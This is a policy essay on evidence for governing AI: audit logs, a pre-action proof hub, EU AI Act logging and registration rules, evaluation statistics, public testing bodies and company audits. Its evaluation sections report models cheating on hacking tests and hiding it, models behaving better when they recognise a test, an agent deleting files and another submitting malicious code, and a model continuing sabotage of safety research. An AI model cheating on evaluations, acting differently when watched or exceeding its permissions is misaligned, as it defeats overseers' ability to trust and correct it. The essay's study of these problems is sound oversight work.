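For each of eight kinds of record, Solozobov generated one complete case and seven damaged ones, 64 in all. In one damaged version the approvals are missing, in another the entries conflict about who acted, and in another only the final action is recorded. Only the complete cases contain enough information to answer the questions. Solozobov then applied five simple rules for deciding whether the records suffice.

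| The records suffice if ... | Cases passed | Wrongly passed | Share of all 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a trace of the decision exists | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| the file has a valid format | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| a signed or chained ledger entry exists | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| four standard documents are all present | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| a checker made for that kind of record approves it | 8 | 0 | 0% |

Passing every case without looking would be wrong 87.5% of the time, so the two weakest rules are hardly better than no check. The three weak rules passed every damaged case in which the approvals or the applicable rule were missing, or the identities conflicted. Solozobov's own scorer, which judges each question separately, wrongly passed none. But it got only 56.25% of its 512 individual judgements right, and only 25% of its judgements about what the agent did. It did no better than the two strict rules when scored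 case by case.

These percentages don't show how often real logs are inadequate. Solozobov deliberately made seven in eight cases defective, and the correct answers come from rules in the same package. With fewer defective cases, all three error rates would fall.

A statute that orders companies to "keep an audit log" relies on one of the weak rules. Legislators would do better to write the eight questions into the statute and let an official ask a company to answer them for a decision picked at random. If the company can't answer them for a routine decision, it won't be able to after a disaster.

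### Evidence before the action

Logs help investigators after damage has been done. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes requiring some of the evidence beforehand, for a short list of consequential actions. The proposal is modelled on how institutions already treat doctors. Nobody inspects a doctor's reasoning before a controlled drug is prescribed, but the prescription needs a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions and a valid licence, each from a separate source. A similar procedure would apply before an AI agent could put new software into service.

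1. The agent declares the action to a gatekeeping program, the hub. The hub issues a random number for that one request and a list of the proofs it needs.
2. The agent collects the proofs from separate services. One confirms that the software passed its tests, another that human reviewers approved it, and another that a security scan found nothing serious. Each service signs its answer with its own secret key and includes the request number and an expiry time.
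3. The hub checks the signatures, the number and the expiry times, then applies a fixed rule. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example the tests must cover at least 80% of the code, two reviewers must have approved, no review comment may be open, and the scan must show no high or critical vulnerability. If anything is missing, the hub refuses.
4. The hub either performs the action itself or gives the agent permission for that action alone. It stores the decision and the signed proofs in a chained log.

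The agent can't forge a proof because it doesn't have the keys, and it can't reuse an old one because the number wouldn't match. On the Swedish server, the hub could have required a signed statement from the backup service that it held a complete copy of the season. Without a copy, the agent couldn't have deleted the files, whatever its reasons. This only works if the agent has no other way to delete files, such as direct access to the production server.

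Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits. The hub can verify that a service signed a statement, but not that the statement is true, so a corrupt backup would pass. A fact can change between the check and the action. An agent can also divide a harmful job into steps that each look legitimate. Somebody still has to decide which actions go on the list. One might add that a company running both the hub and all the services would in effect be vouching for itself. There is a working prototype, but no measurement of how much delay the checks cause.

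Still, these records would be better evidence than an ordinary log, because several parties would have signed them before anyone knew something would go wrong. Few governments are close to asking for them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for limiting AI systems' permissions and controlling their deployment.

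### What European law requires, and from when

The EU AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Annex III lists high-risk purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Annex I lists laws on products, such as medical devices, in which an AI safety component can be high-risk. An agent that edits television footage falls under neither annex, so the Act would not have required a log in the Swedish case.

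The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Developers of other systems must log events "relevant for" spotting risks and monitoring the system, and each developer decides what that covers. Technical standards are supposed to make such duties precise. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

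Developers and deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* quotes the wording for deployers, which covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The Act limits the developer's duty in the same way. If a cloud host controls the logs, possibly neither has to keep them, so a careful buyer will settle in the contract who must.

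None of this applies yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted it in July, citing late standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including documentation of training compute |
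| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including registration in the EU database |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Logging, six-month retention and the other high-risk duties, for Annex III purposes |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in Annex I products |
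| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The 2030 row reflects an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin. These systems don't have to comply until their developers significantly change the design, and developers can keep selling new copies in the meantime. For example, a company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could sell it for years without the logging the Act describes. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final date for complying.

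According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*, the duty to register these systems "formally remains applicable" from August 2026, because the delay covers only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems and registration is in the fifth. But the article that defines high-risk systems is in the first section, so until December 2027 a company could argue that no system is yet legally high-risk, even though the duty to register high-risk systems applies.

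### A harm discovered in month eight

Suppose a recruitment company starts using a screening tool on 1 January 2028 and deletes every log entry after six months. In mid-August, an employee notices that the tool has been marking down applicants who took time off to care for a relative. The entries from before mid-February are already gone, so an applicant rejected on 20 January cannot find out what score the tool gave, what the score was based on or whether a person looked at it.

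Automatic deletion also continues during a dispute. If the company takes two months to answer the first complaint and nobody turns deletion off, all records from before mid-April will be lost too. The company has probably not broken any retention rule. A regulator could argue that six months was too short for a hiring tool, because the Act requires a period suited to the purpose and rejected applicants rarely learn quickly why they were rejected, but most companies will assume the minimum is enough.

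Some evidence survives. The developer must keep the technical documentation for ten years, and the applicant may have kept the application. If the developer also kept the old version of the model, which the Act does not clearly require, an investigator could run it on a few hundred applications to see whether it marks down carers. That might prove a pattern, but not what happened to this applicant on 20 January. The result of the claim would depend on the burden of proof.

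Two rules would help here. The first is a duty to stop deleting logs as soon as a credible complaint arrives, which would have saved everything from mid-February onwards. Lodged hashes wouldn't have done this, since they only show whether a log has been changed and can't restore it once it's deleted. The second rule is to keep a short record of each decision for three years, with the version number, the score, the reviewer's name and a code in place of the applicant's name. The applicant from January could then at least show which version produced the decision and whether anyone reviewed it.

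### Registers and voluntary disclosure

An applicant also has to know that an AI system was involved, and public registers might help with that. Article 49 of the AI Act, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 49*, requires developers to register Annex III systems in an EU database before putting them on the market. Systems that operate critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. Developers must also register Annex III systems that they have concluded are exempt because they pose no significant risk.

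The database will have large gaps even if everyone complies. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database, a deployer has to register its use of a system only if it is a public authority or acts for one. So the public will be able to see that a hiring tool is on sale, but not which employers use it. Only certain authorities can see entries for some security-related systems. Statewatch's *Annex II* marks the fields that developers of police, migration and border systems do not have to fill in.

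The July amendments removed two more fields, both from the entry for exempt systems: a short summary of why the developer thinks the system is not high-risk, and the list of countries where it is on sale. The European Union kept the duty to register, calling it "crucial" for public accountability, and national authorities can still ask to see the developer's assessment. The change probably spares developers a paragraph of writing per system. But journalists and competitors can no longer use the register to spot a weak justification, and an authority has to suspect one before it asks for the assessment.

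Elsewhere, officials have failed to fill in the registers. In Britain, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that public bodies had published only 33 records of their algorithmic tools by that January. Nobody can calculate what share of the total that was from the register alone, because it doesn't list the tools that public bodies left out. An auditor would have to compare it with another source, such as the government's purchasing records.

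The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Rishi Bommasani and other academics compile, scores companies' voluntary disclosure on 100 questions about how they build their models and what happens after release. In the 2025 edition the average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and how people use their models after release, so outsiders have the least information about several of the records in the first table.

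The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change because the 2025 edition had new questions and included companies that had never taken part before. A high score also doesn't show that what a company disclosed is accurate. But scores ranged from 14 to 95, and if IBM can answer nearly all the questions, trade secrecy is a poor explanation for a company that answers only one in seven. IBM may, however, have less to lose from publishing than a company at the frontier.

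### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Full logs are dangerous to keep. They contain what users typed, often about other people, and they let employers watch their staff closely. Khan and K S found what looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 log entries, spread over 16 of the 45 sessions they studied. A law that makes companies keep such logs for years also increases the risk that someone will steal this data.

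The prototype filters the material before writing it to the log. It leaves out messages, commands and outputs, and records only what kind of event took place, when, and whether it succeeded. The log contained none of the passwords. But the filter also removes the instruction an agent received, which an investigator would need to find out why the agent deleted a season. The company can therefore keep the full text for six months under tight access rules and the filtered log for three years. If the chain includes only a hash of each sensitive text, mixed with a random value so that nobody can guess the text from the hash, the company can later delete the text and the chain will still pass verification.

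Trade secrets are a good reason to keep a record from the public, but a weak reason to keep it from a regulator bound to confidentiality. Competitors could learn a lot about a developer's methods from a list of every change to a model. A regulator can hold the list under seal, or hold only its hash and demand the full list when a dispute arises. The drawback is that outsiders then have to trust the regulator, and agencies sometimes become too friendly with the industries they oversee.

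The available figures on storage and verification speed are encouraging but narrow. Khan and K S found that their filtered log took up 20% of the space of the raw one and that a computer could verify about 126,000 entries a second. A company whose agents produce one terabyte of raw logs a month would need 36 terabytes to keep everything for three years. If the same ratio holds, keeping the raw logs for six months and the filtered ones for three years would take 6 + 7.2 = 13.2 terabytes.

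Storing records costs less than employing people to decide what to log, answer requests and keep registers current, and Khan and K S did not measure that work. The work will burden a small company more than Google. It therefore makes sense to ask for the full set of records only where a system can do serious damage, and to ask a small firm with a low-risk product for little more than a version number and the name of whoever approved it.

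## Testing AI systems and knowing what the tests show

An official deciding on an AI system's release needs to know what the system will do, but records only show what it has already done. The main evidence of future behavior is an evaluation, a test of what the system can do or tends to do. Getting from a test score to a safety claim takes several steps, and each can go wrong. Suppose a company tests a health chatbot that it expects to answer ten million questions a day.

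| Step | The chatbot | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | It almost never recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine | Nobody has defined "almost never" or "dangerous" |
| Measure | A second AI model marks each answer as safe or dangerous | The marker overlooks doses that are dangerous only for children |
| Sample | 3,000 questions about medicines | The developer trained the chatbot on some of them |
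| Result | No dangerous answers | The company tested an earlier version |
| Inference to real use | It will be safe for the public | People ask other questions, or the chatbot behaves differently when it recognises a test |

A test can be easy to mark and still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's GPT-4 made headlines by passing the bar exam, but Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that lawyers do much besides sitting exams. Test questions also become a poorer sample of what a model can do if they leak before the test. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco recall in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that OpenAI accidentally mixed several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into GPT-4's training data.

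A model can make its test result misleading by cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives models hacking tasks in which they must find a hidden string of characters without breaking set rules. According to UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, every model in the analysis tried to break the rules in some runs, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or probing the test software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, so asking them couldn't replace checking. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of the published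 scores, which slows their work.

A model looks more capable than it is when it cheats on a test, and less capable when testers give it too little computing power. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a finding that agents' measured capability changes when testers raise the limit on computing power. A developer could therefore make its model look unable to carry out a cyberattack by setting a low limit. A test report should state that limit, the model version and whether the safeguards were on.

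### What a clean result allows

Suppose the chatbot passes all 3,000 trials. If it gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives about the same answer. At ten million uses a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 dangerous answers daily.

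The true rate could be well below this bound, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from one in 100,000. A chatbot with that rate would pass all 3,000 trials 97% of the time and then give dangerous advice to 100 people a day.

| What the company did, with no failures found | 95% upper bound | Daily failures the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 independent trials | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| The same, with a marker that misses half of all failures | 0.2% | 20,000 |
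| 300 questions asked ten times each, with the same answer every time | 1% | 100,000 |
| 30 million independent trials | 0.00001% | 1 |

The third row matters in practice because developers can easily produce thousands of trials by rewording a few hundred questions. The last row shows why tests alone can rarely support a claim about very rare harms, so a safety case also needs other evidence, such as a separate filter that blocks dangerous doses.

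All four bounds assume that the test questions resemble the ones users ask. Suppose 1% of users ask about a child's dose, and the chatbot answers 20% of those questions incorrectly, but the test includes none of them. The chatbot will give 20,000 dangerous answers a day, twice what the first bound allows, and a larger test that also omits these questions won't detect the problem.

### Models that recognise a test

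A model may also behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent measurement of this recognition in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts of chats and agents' work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models whether each transcript came from a test, using up to five yes-or-no questions chosen to suit each model.

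They scored the answers with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested always did best, and all three companies have since released newer ones. An earlier 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, with 1,000 transcripts and nine models, found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents.

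These scores show what models can recognise when asked, but not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. The real-use transcripts came from public sources, which may differ from a company's actual traffic. Li and colleagues also found that 11.25% of the variation in scores for these transcripts depended on which model had written the transcript. Ideally none would, and they only partly corrected for this.

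Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. When its researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising tests, although suppressing a feature can have other effects.

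In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied open models and found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, though they examined behaviour in depth in just one model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study, in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the test.

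Even a modest effect would weaken the chatbot's result. Suppose it recognises 90% of the tests and is always careful when it does. Only the other 300 trials then show how it treats people it takes for real users. The upper bound on its failure rate with those users rises from 0.1% to 1%, or 100,000 failures a day if it takes all users for real. The company can't calculate this correction because it doesn't know which trials the chatbot failed to recognise. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, since the model may misbehave in a simulation because nothing there has real consequences.

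Testers can make tests more realistic. OpenAI researchers took real conversations, removed the last answer and had the model under test write a new one. When Li and colleagues tried this, traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend publishing a recognition score next to every safety result, which takes little effort and would at least help regulators see which results to distrust. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, adds that governments should make sure models' written reasoning stays readable to humans. That would help, but the cheating study found that models often broke the rules without mentioning it in their reasoning.

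### Who writes the tests, and how they wear out

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that people who know how others will measure them start working toward the measure instead of the goal. Gasser and colleagues call this the measurement trap. Volkswagen's engineers did it deliberately, with software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. An AI developer could do the same, but Gasser and colleagues worry more that if training rewards high scores, a model can learn to do well on the test without any engineer deciding to cheat.

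One proposal is to use several measures instead of a single score, and to review regularly whether each one still tracks the risk. Every major test would expire on a set date unless somebody revalidated it. Warning signs that a test has stopped tracking the risk include a sudden run of near-perfect scores, or scores that rise while real-world results do not improve.

Models don't normally learn from an evaluation while it is under way. Someone has to use the results to train or select the next version, so a tester can keep a test useful for longer by keeping the questions secret. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that NIST, the American standards agency, introduced a platform in July that grades models on exclusive data. But secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions are any good. A law with a sunset clause for tests should also specify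 what happens to new models if a test lapses before its replacement is ready.

Abdu and Jacobs object to AI companies choosing their own tests and describing the results in the language of technical standards. A standard, such as one for medical devices, is a procedure that experts and interested groups negotiate, and evaluations then check products against it. In AI, evaluations came before standards. Companies pick from many competing benchmarks or write their own, so the language of standards makes a company's own choice look like a settled consensus. The practice also makes AI engineers look like experts on child safety or elections.

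In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the AI company Scale had released DualChem, a benchmark intended to help government agencies judge models' risks in chemistry. Scale released it through a partnership with CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre. DualChem may be an excellent test, but if Scale largely decided by itself which chemical knowledge counts as dangerous, agencies will be relying on a company's judgement even though the benchmark carries CAISSI's name.

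Abdu and Jacobs want standards to be written before evaluations, using procedures that represent the public interest in both. They don't expect this to remove politics from testing. The process would also be slow, as the late standards for the EU AI Act show, and companies won't stop releasing models while committees negotiate.

A flawed common test is usually better than many private ones. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* observes that governments, companies and researchers increasingly use their own methods, which makes it much harder to compare results and learn from them. If two companies each report that their chatbot fails 0.1% of the time on their own tests, a regulator can't tell which chatbot is safer. A shared test would let the regulator compare them, and critics would need to find its flaws only once.

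A shared test is more useful for comparing products than for deciding whether they are safe. If it has no questions about medicine doses for children, for example, it could rank two chatbots correctly but pass both when both should fail. Developers also have a reason to train their models for a shared test. One compromise is to publish some of the questions, keep the rest secret, and replace the secret ones regularly. If a model does much better on the public questions than on secret ones of equal difficulty, its developer has probably trained it for the test.

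### What public testing bodies add

A public body is well placed to keep test questions secret, because rival companies are unlikely to trust one another with them. It can also give competitors the same test. In July, AISI and the American centre jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. A public body can also publish results that a developer might prefer to withhold. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

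Governments also have knowledge that companies lack. In November 2024 the American institute set up a task force on national security testing with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) says the task force's status has been unclear since the government reorganised the institute in June 2025.

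Access is the weak point in AISI's testing of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which depends on voluntary collaboration. The access can be generous. Anthropic gave AISI a version of Claude Opus 4.5 before release, and AISI can switch off a model's built-in filters to find out what the model could do if they failed. But in the cheating study, AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave both out of that part of the analysis.

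Testing without filters is dangerous too. On 28 July, an agent that AISI was testing submitted a malicious code change to a real public software project. AISI stopped the related tests and later published an account of the incident. A law that gives testers more access should also require them to secure their own systems.

The two national bodies differ greatly in what they publish. The UK's AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and has released test results, software tools and the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing. In April it reported that when testers placed models partway through sabotaging safety research, Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. It warned that models' growing awareness of tests complicates such results.

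CAISSI is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November. Its staff have also been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raises a separate question about independence. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but had not disclosed the document, the measures or a start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). Outsiders cannot check a method they have never seen. Secret results can still guide officials, and some findings about weapons should stay secret, but a summary with the dangerous details removed would let outsiders check at least part of the method.

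Both bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members, including the European Union, Japan and Kenya. Members have tested agents together, and in July the network issued its first guidance on automated testing. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guidance is for outside evaluators and others who assess models for governments and businesses. The guidance is a modest start on the common methods the Atlantic Council wants.

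The network has not settled how to test whole systems, as opposed to the models inside them, and this matters for agents. A test of the model behind the Swedish television agent could have measured how often the model deletes the wrong files, but it could not have shown whether the production company had given the agent access to the only copy of a season.

### Testing after release

Once a system is in use, testers no longer have to guess what people will ask it. Suppose the chatbot's developer has doctors review a random 3,000 real answers each day. On the first day, about 30 would concern children's doses and about six of those would be wrong, so the doctors would quickly find the problem that the original test could not reveal. If 30 days then passed without a failure, the upper bound would be 3 ÷ 90,000, or about 0.003%, which is some 330 failures a day. The doctors would be reading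 people's health questions, so the privacy rules for logs should apply to these reviews too.

Few organisations monitor AI systems well after release. Gasser and colleagues describe a NIST report from March 2026, which found that this monitoring gets far less money and attention than testing before release and has no common vocabulary. The report divides monitoring into six kinds, which cover whether the system functions, how it operates, how people interact with it, its security, its legal compliance and its large-scale effects.

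Testing whether a system improves people's work requires a comparison with people who don't have it, so reviewing its answers isn't enough. Ho and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which Colorado's labour department tested an AI assistant that helped staff establish the facts in benefit claims. Staff who used it liked it, and their work improved on past performance, but they saved no time compared with the control group. If the department had relied on a survey and last year's figures, it might have bought the tool for a benefit that didn't exist. The trial also suggested that the assistant may make different reviewers' decisions more consistent, which could be a better reason to buy it.

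A trial of this kind is unlikely to detect rare harms, since a few hundred cases will probably not include an error that occurs once in 10,000. An agency could run a trial to find out whether a tool works, then keep sampling the tool's decisions to look for errors.

Different people also notice different faults. NIST's ARIA pilot tested seven AI applications with 51 red teamers, who try to make a system fail, and 19 field testers, who use it normally. Experts then annotated the conversations. For one application, the field testers rated the risk of invalid output at 5.00 out of 10, while the experts rated it at 3.58. For another, the experts rated it at 3.52 and the red teamers at 2.24. The pilot was small and used harmless stand-ins for real risks, such as a system that must not reveal television spoilers. Its results support combining methods but don't show which group is right.

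American federal agencies must test high-impact AI under realistic conditions before using it, and monitor it afterwards. These duties rest on White House guidance, which the next president could withdraw. Procurement law is more durable, and allows agencies to demand prototypes and continuing evidence of quality from suppliers. Private buyers have to negotiate for the same rights. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that only at the last minute got a ban on any "test or review" of an AI product removed from the licence it was about to sign.

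Legal duties haven't yet produced many evaluations. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications affecting people's rights in 2024, including facial recognition, but its 2025 evaluation plan doesn't mention any of them. The Treasury employs more than 100,000 people, fewer than five of them full-time evaluators. A bipartisan commission had recommended letting agencies spend a small share of their programme budgets on evaluation, but Congress left that out of its 2018 law on evidence in policymaking and told agencies to use the procedures and systems they already had.

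## Auditing the companies that build AI

Suppose a company that sells a chatbot to law firms promises, "We never train our models on customer data." Testers could question the chatbot for a year without finding out whether this is true, because the evidence is in the company's files, data centres and engineers' memories, which the law firms can't access. The company could also keep the promise in June and break it in July without any visible change in the chatbot.

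An audit can check promises like this if the auditor has access to the company's internal information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for auditing frontier developers. Auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, the theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. The plan borrows many of its methods from financial auditors and potential buyers, to whom companies already show confidential material.

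Some of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI systems, so its support for auditing deserves some caution. Casper and Bommasani, who disagreed in their papers about how much evidence regulation needs, are both authors, although the paper notes that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

### Why auditors should look at the whole company

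An auditor who assesses one model correctly can still draw the wrong conclusion about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

- The auditor examines the best-known product and misses the others. A developer also has research models, previews for partners and versions adapted for single customers. The team behind the public chatbot might exclude customer data while a research team down the corridor trains on it.
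- The settings change after the audit. The model stays the same, but someone gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter, and the audited version is no longer the one on sale.
- Safe parts make an unsafe whole. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat and still help when a program splits the job into a hundred innocent-looking steps. The opposite also happens, when strong controls keep a worrying model fairly safe.
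- The company guards the wrong door. Its public service may have excellent security while its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, sit on a poorly protected server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any safeguards.

The paper therefore recommends that lead auditors study a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. Auditors need to examine hardware because even an unannounced large training run uses chips. They also need to understand governance so that, when they read a safety document, they know who wrote it and what would have happened to the writer for being more critical.

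A company-wide audit takes longer than a narrow one, and an auditor will find it much harder to grade a "safety culture" than to count failed tests. A hospital that wants to buy one chatbot may learn more from a narrow audit of that chatbot. Brundage and colleagues allow narrow audits but want each report to list what the audit left out, so that readers don't mistake a verdict on one product for a verdict on the company.

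### An audit from start to finish

The auditor and the company first agree on the scope, which for the law firms' chatbot means deciding what the promise covers. "Customer" might leave out people with free accounts. "Data" might mean what users type but not the files they upload, the ratings they give or the summaries another model writes of their chats. "Training" might not include training the filters that screen conversations. The contract records these choices, but it should also let the auditor widen the inquiry, since a company can otherwise meet narrow definitions while using customers' data in ways the promise seemed to rule out.

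The auditor next needs a standard, which can be the law, the company's own published policies or good practice in the industry. No detailed and generally accepted set of criteria exists for frontier AI, so auditors have to write some of their own. They should write down their questions, their measures and what counts as a pass before they see any results. Otherwise an auditor who finds customer emails in three data sets that should have none may be tempted to pass the company anyway.

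The auditor would then need a list of every data set, a record of every training run, the customer contracts and permission to interview staff. The company can protect its secrets by making auditors read sensitive files on its premises or on monitored laptops, or by showing those files only to a few members of the team under a stricter confidentiality agreement. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried software called PySyft, which protects both the tester's questions and the developer's model during an evaluation, but so far only with small models that no customer uses.

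If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which might otherwise be better off withholding unfavorable information.

Once access is agreed, the auditor can choose training files and trace each one to its source, and check that the model being audited is the version on sale. If the audit includes tests of the model, the company should agree not to keep the questions or train on them. The auditor can include distinctive phrases in the questions to check later whether the company trained on them.

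Interviews show whether staff follow the written policy. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) provides a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, a set of questions for each person, a rubric for grading both the process and its results, and a report template. Suppose the chart gives a privacy manager the final word on every new data set, but the engineer who loads the data has never heard of the manager. Auditors would need interviews to discover this, because no document in the company's files would show it.

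The findings should include the scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the level of confidence, the conclusion, the reasons for it and recommended repairs. A second auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the main steps. They could do that with "We traced 40 of 400 data sets to their sources and found client emails in one, which the company deleted on 3 May", but not with "We found no significant concerns".

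The company being audited reads a draft before the report is final. This is fair because auditors make mistakes. An auditor may, for example, take a document for a client's private contract when it came from a public court archive. But the review also gives the company a chance to wear the auditor down with objections. Brundage and colleagues would let the company comment only at set points, keep its objections and the auditor's answers on file, and send unresolved disputes to arbitration while the rest of the audit continues.

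They propose several versions of the audit report. The board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, while the public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. The statement is important because a company that writes its own summary can shorten "complied, with four serious exceptions" to "complied".

Finally, the conclusion should expire, because it depends on conditions such as a particular model version and list of data suppliers. The paper would have certification lapse or drop to a lower grade when those change. Governance changes slowly, so reviewing it once or twice a year is enough. A new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would monitor the settings that change daily. But nobody has agreed how big a change must be to end a certificate. Customers will learn to ignore expiry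 warnings if every small update ends it, but a certificate that ends only when there is a new model may describe a product that no longer exists.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit justifies and how much the auditors take on trust. The last column gives their January 2026 forecasts. The forecasts for the upper three levels assumed new investment.

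| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they take on trust | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | One system, in several versions and with its filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | Most of what the company tells them | Yes, in early pilots |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper access to the main systems; samples of logs; records of computing use; safety cases; records of decisions; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't deceiving them | By mid-2026 |
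| AAL-3, high | Years, with continuous monitoring | The inner workings of every model; detailed logs; all relevant staff; any area that worries them | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | That nobody has corrupted the chip supply or broken the cryptography | Not yet; perhaps late 2027 |

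The biggest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes, sloppiness and gaps in the paperwork, but they will probably miss a deliberate lie. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant for opponents who expect each other to cheat, such as two governments checking a treaty. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and recommends that the most advanced developers reach AAL-2 soon.

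METR's October 2026 review of the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents found gaps in them. The review also shows that outsiders can already get deep access to part of a frontier company.

The law firms' chatbot illustrates what an auditor can learn at each level. At AAL-1, the auditor can obtain a signed statement that the company doesn't train on customer data and check the documents provided for contradictions. The auditor can also open a customer account, type in some invented phrases and check whether a later model repeats them. The company would need to explain any repeated phrase, but finding none would tell the auditor little, because models rarely repeat something they saw once in training. If the auditor finds no contradiction, an honest report would conclude only that the company says it keeps its promise and that three weeks of work found nothing to contradict it.

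At AAL-2, the auditor can open some of the data. Suppose the company lists 400 data sets and the auditor traces 40 chosen at random. If 20 of the 400 contain customer data, the chance of catching at least one is about 88%. If only one does, the chance is 10%. This level is therefore much more likely to detect a habit than a single lapse, although a promise containing the word "never" covers both. The auditor also draws the sample from the company's own list, so it can't include a data set that was left off, although an engineer might mention the omitted data set in an interview.

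An AAL-3 auditor could trace all 400 data sets and watch new ones arrive. Records of computing use would help expose a large training run missing from the company's account. They would help less with checking this promise, because a company can adjust an existing model on a few thousand client emails with a tiny fraction of the computing power that the original training took, so the auditor would have to trace the data as well.

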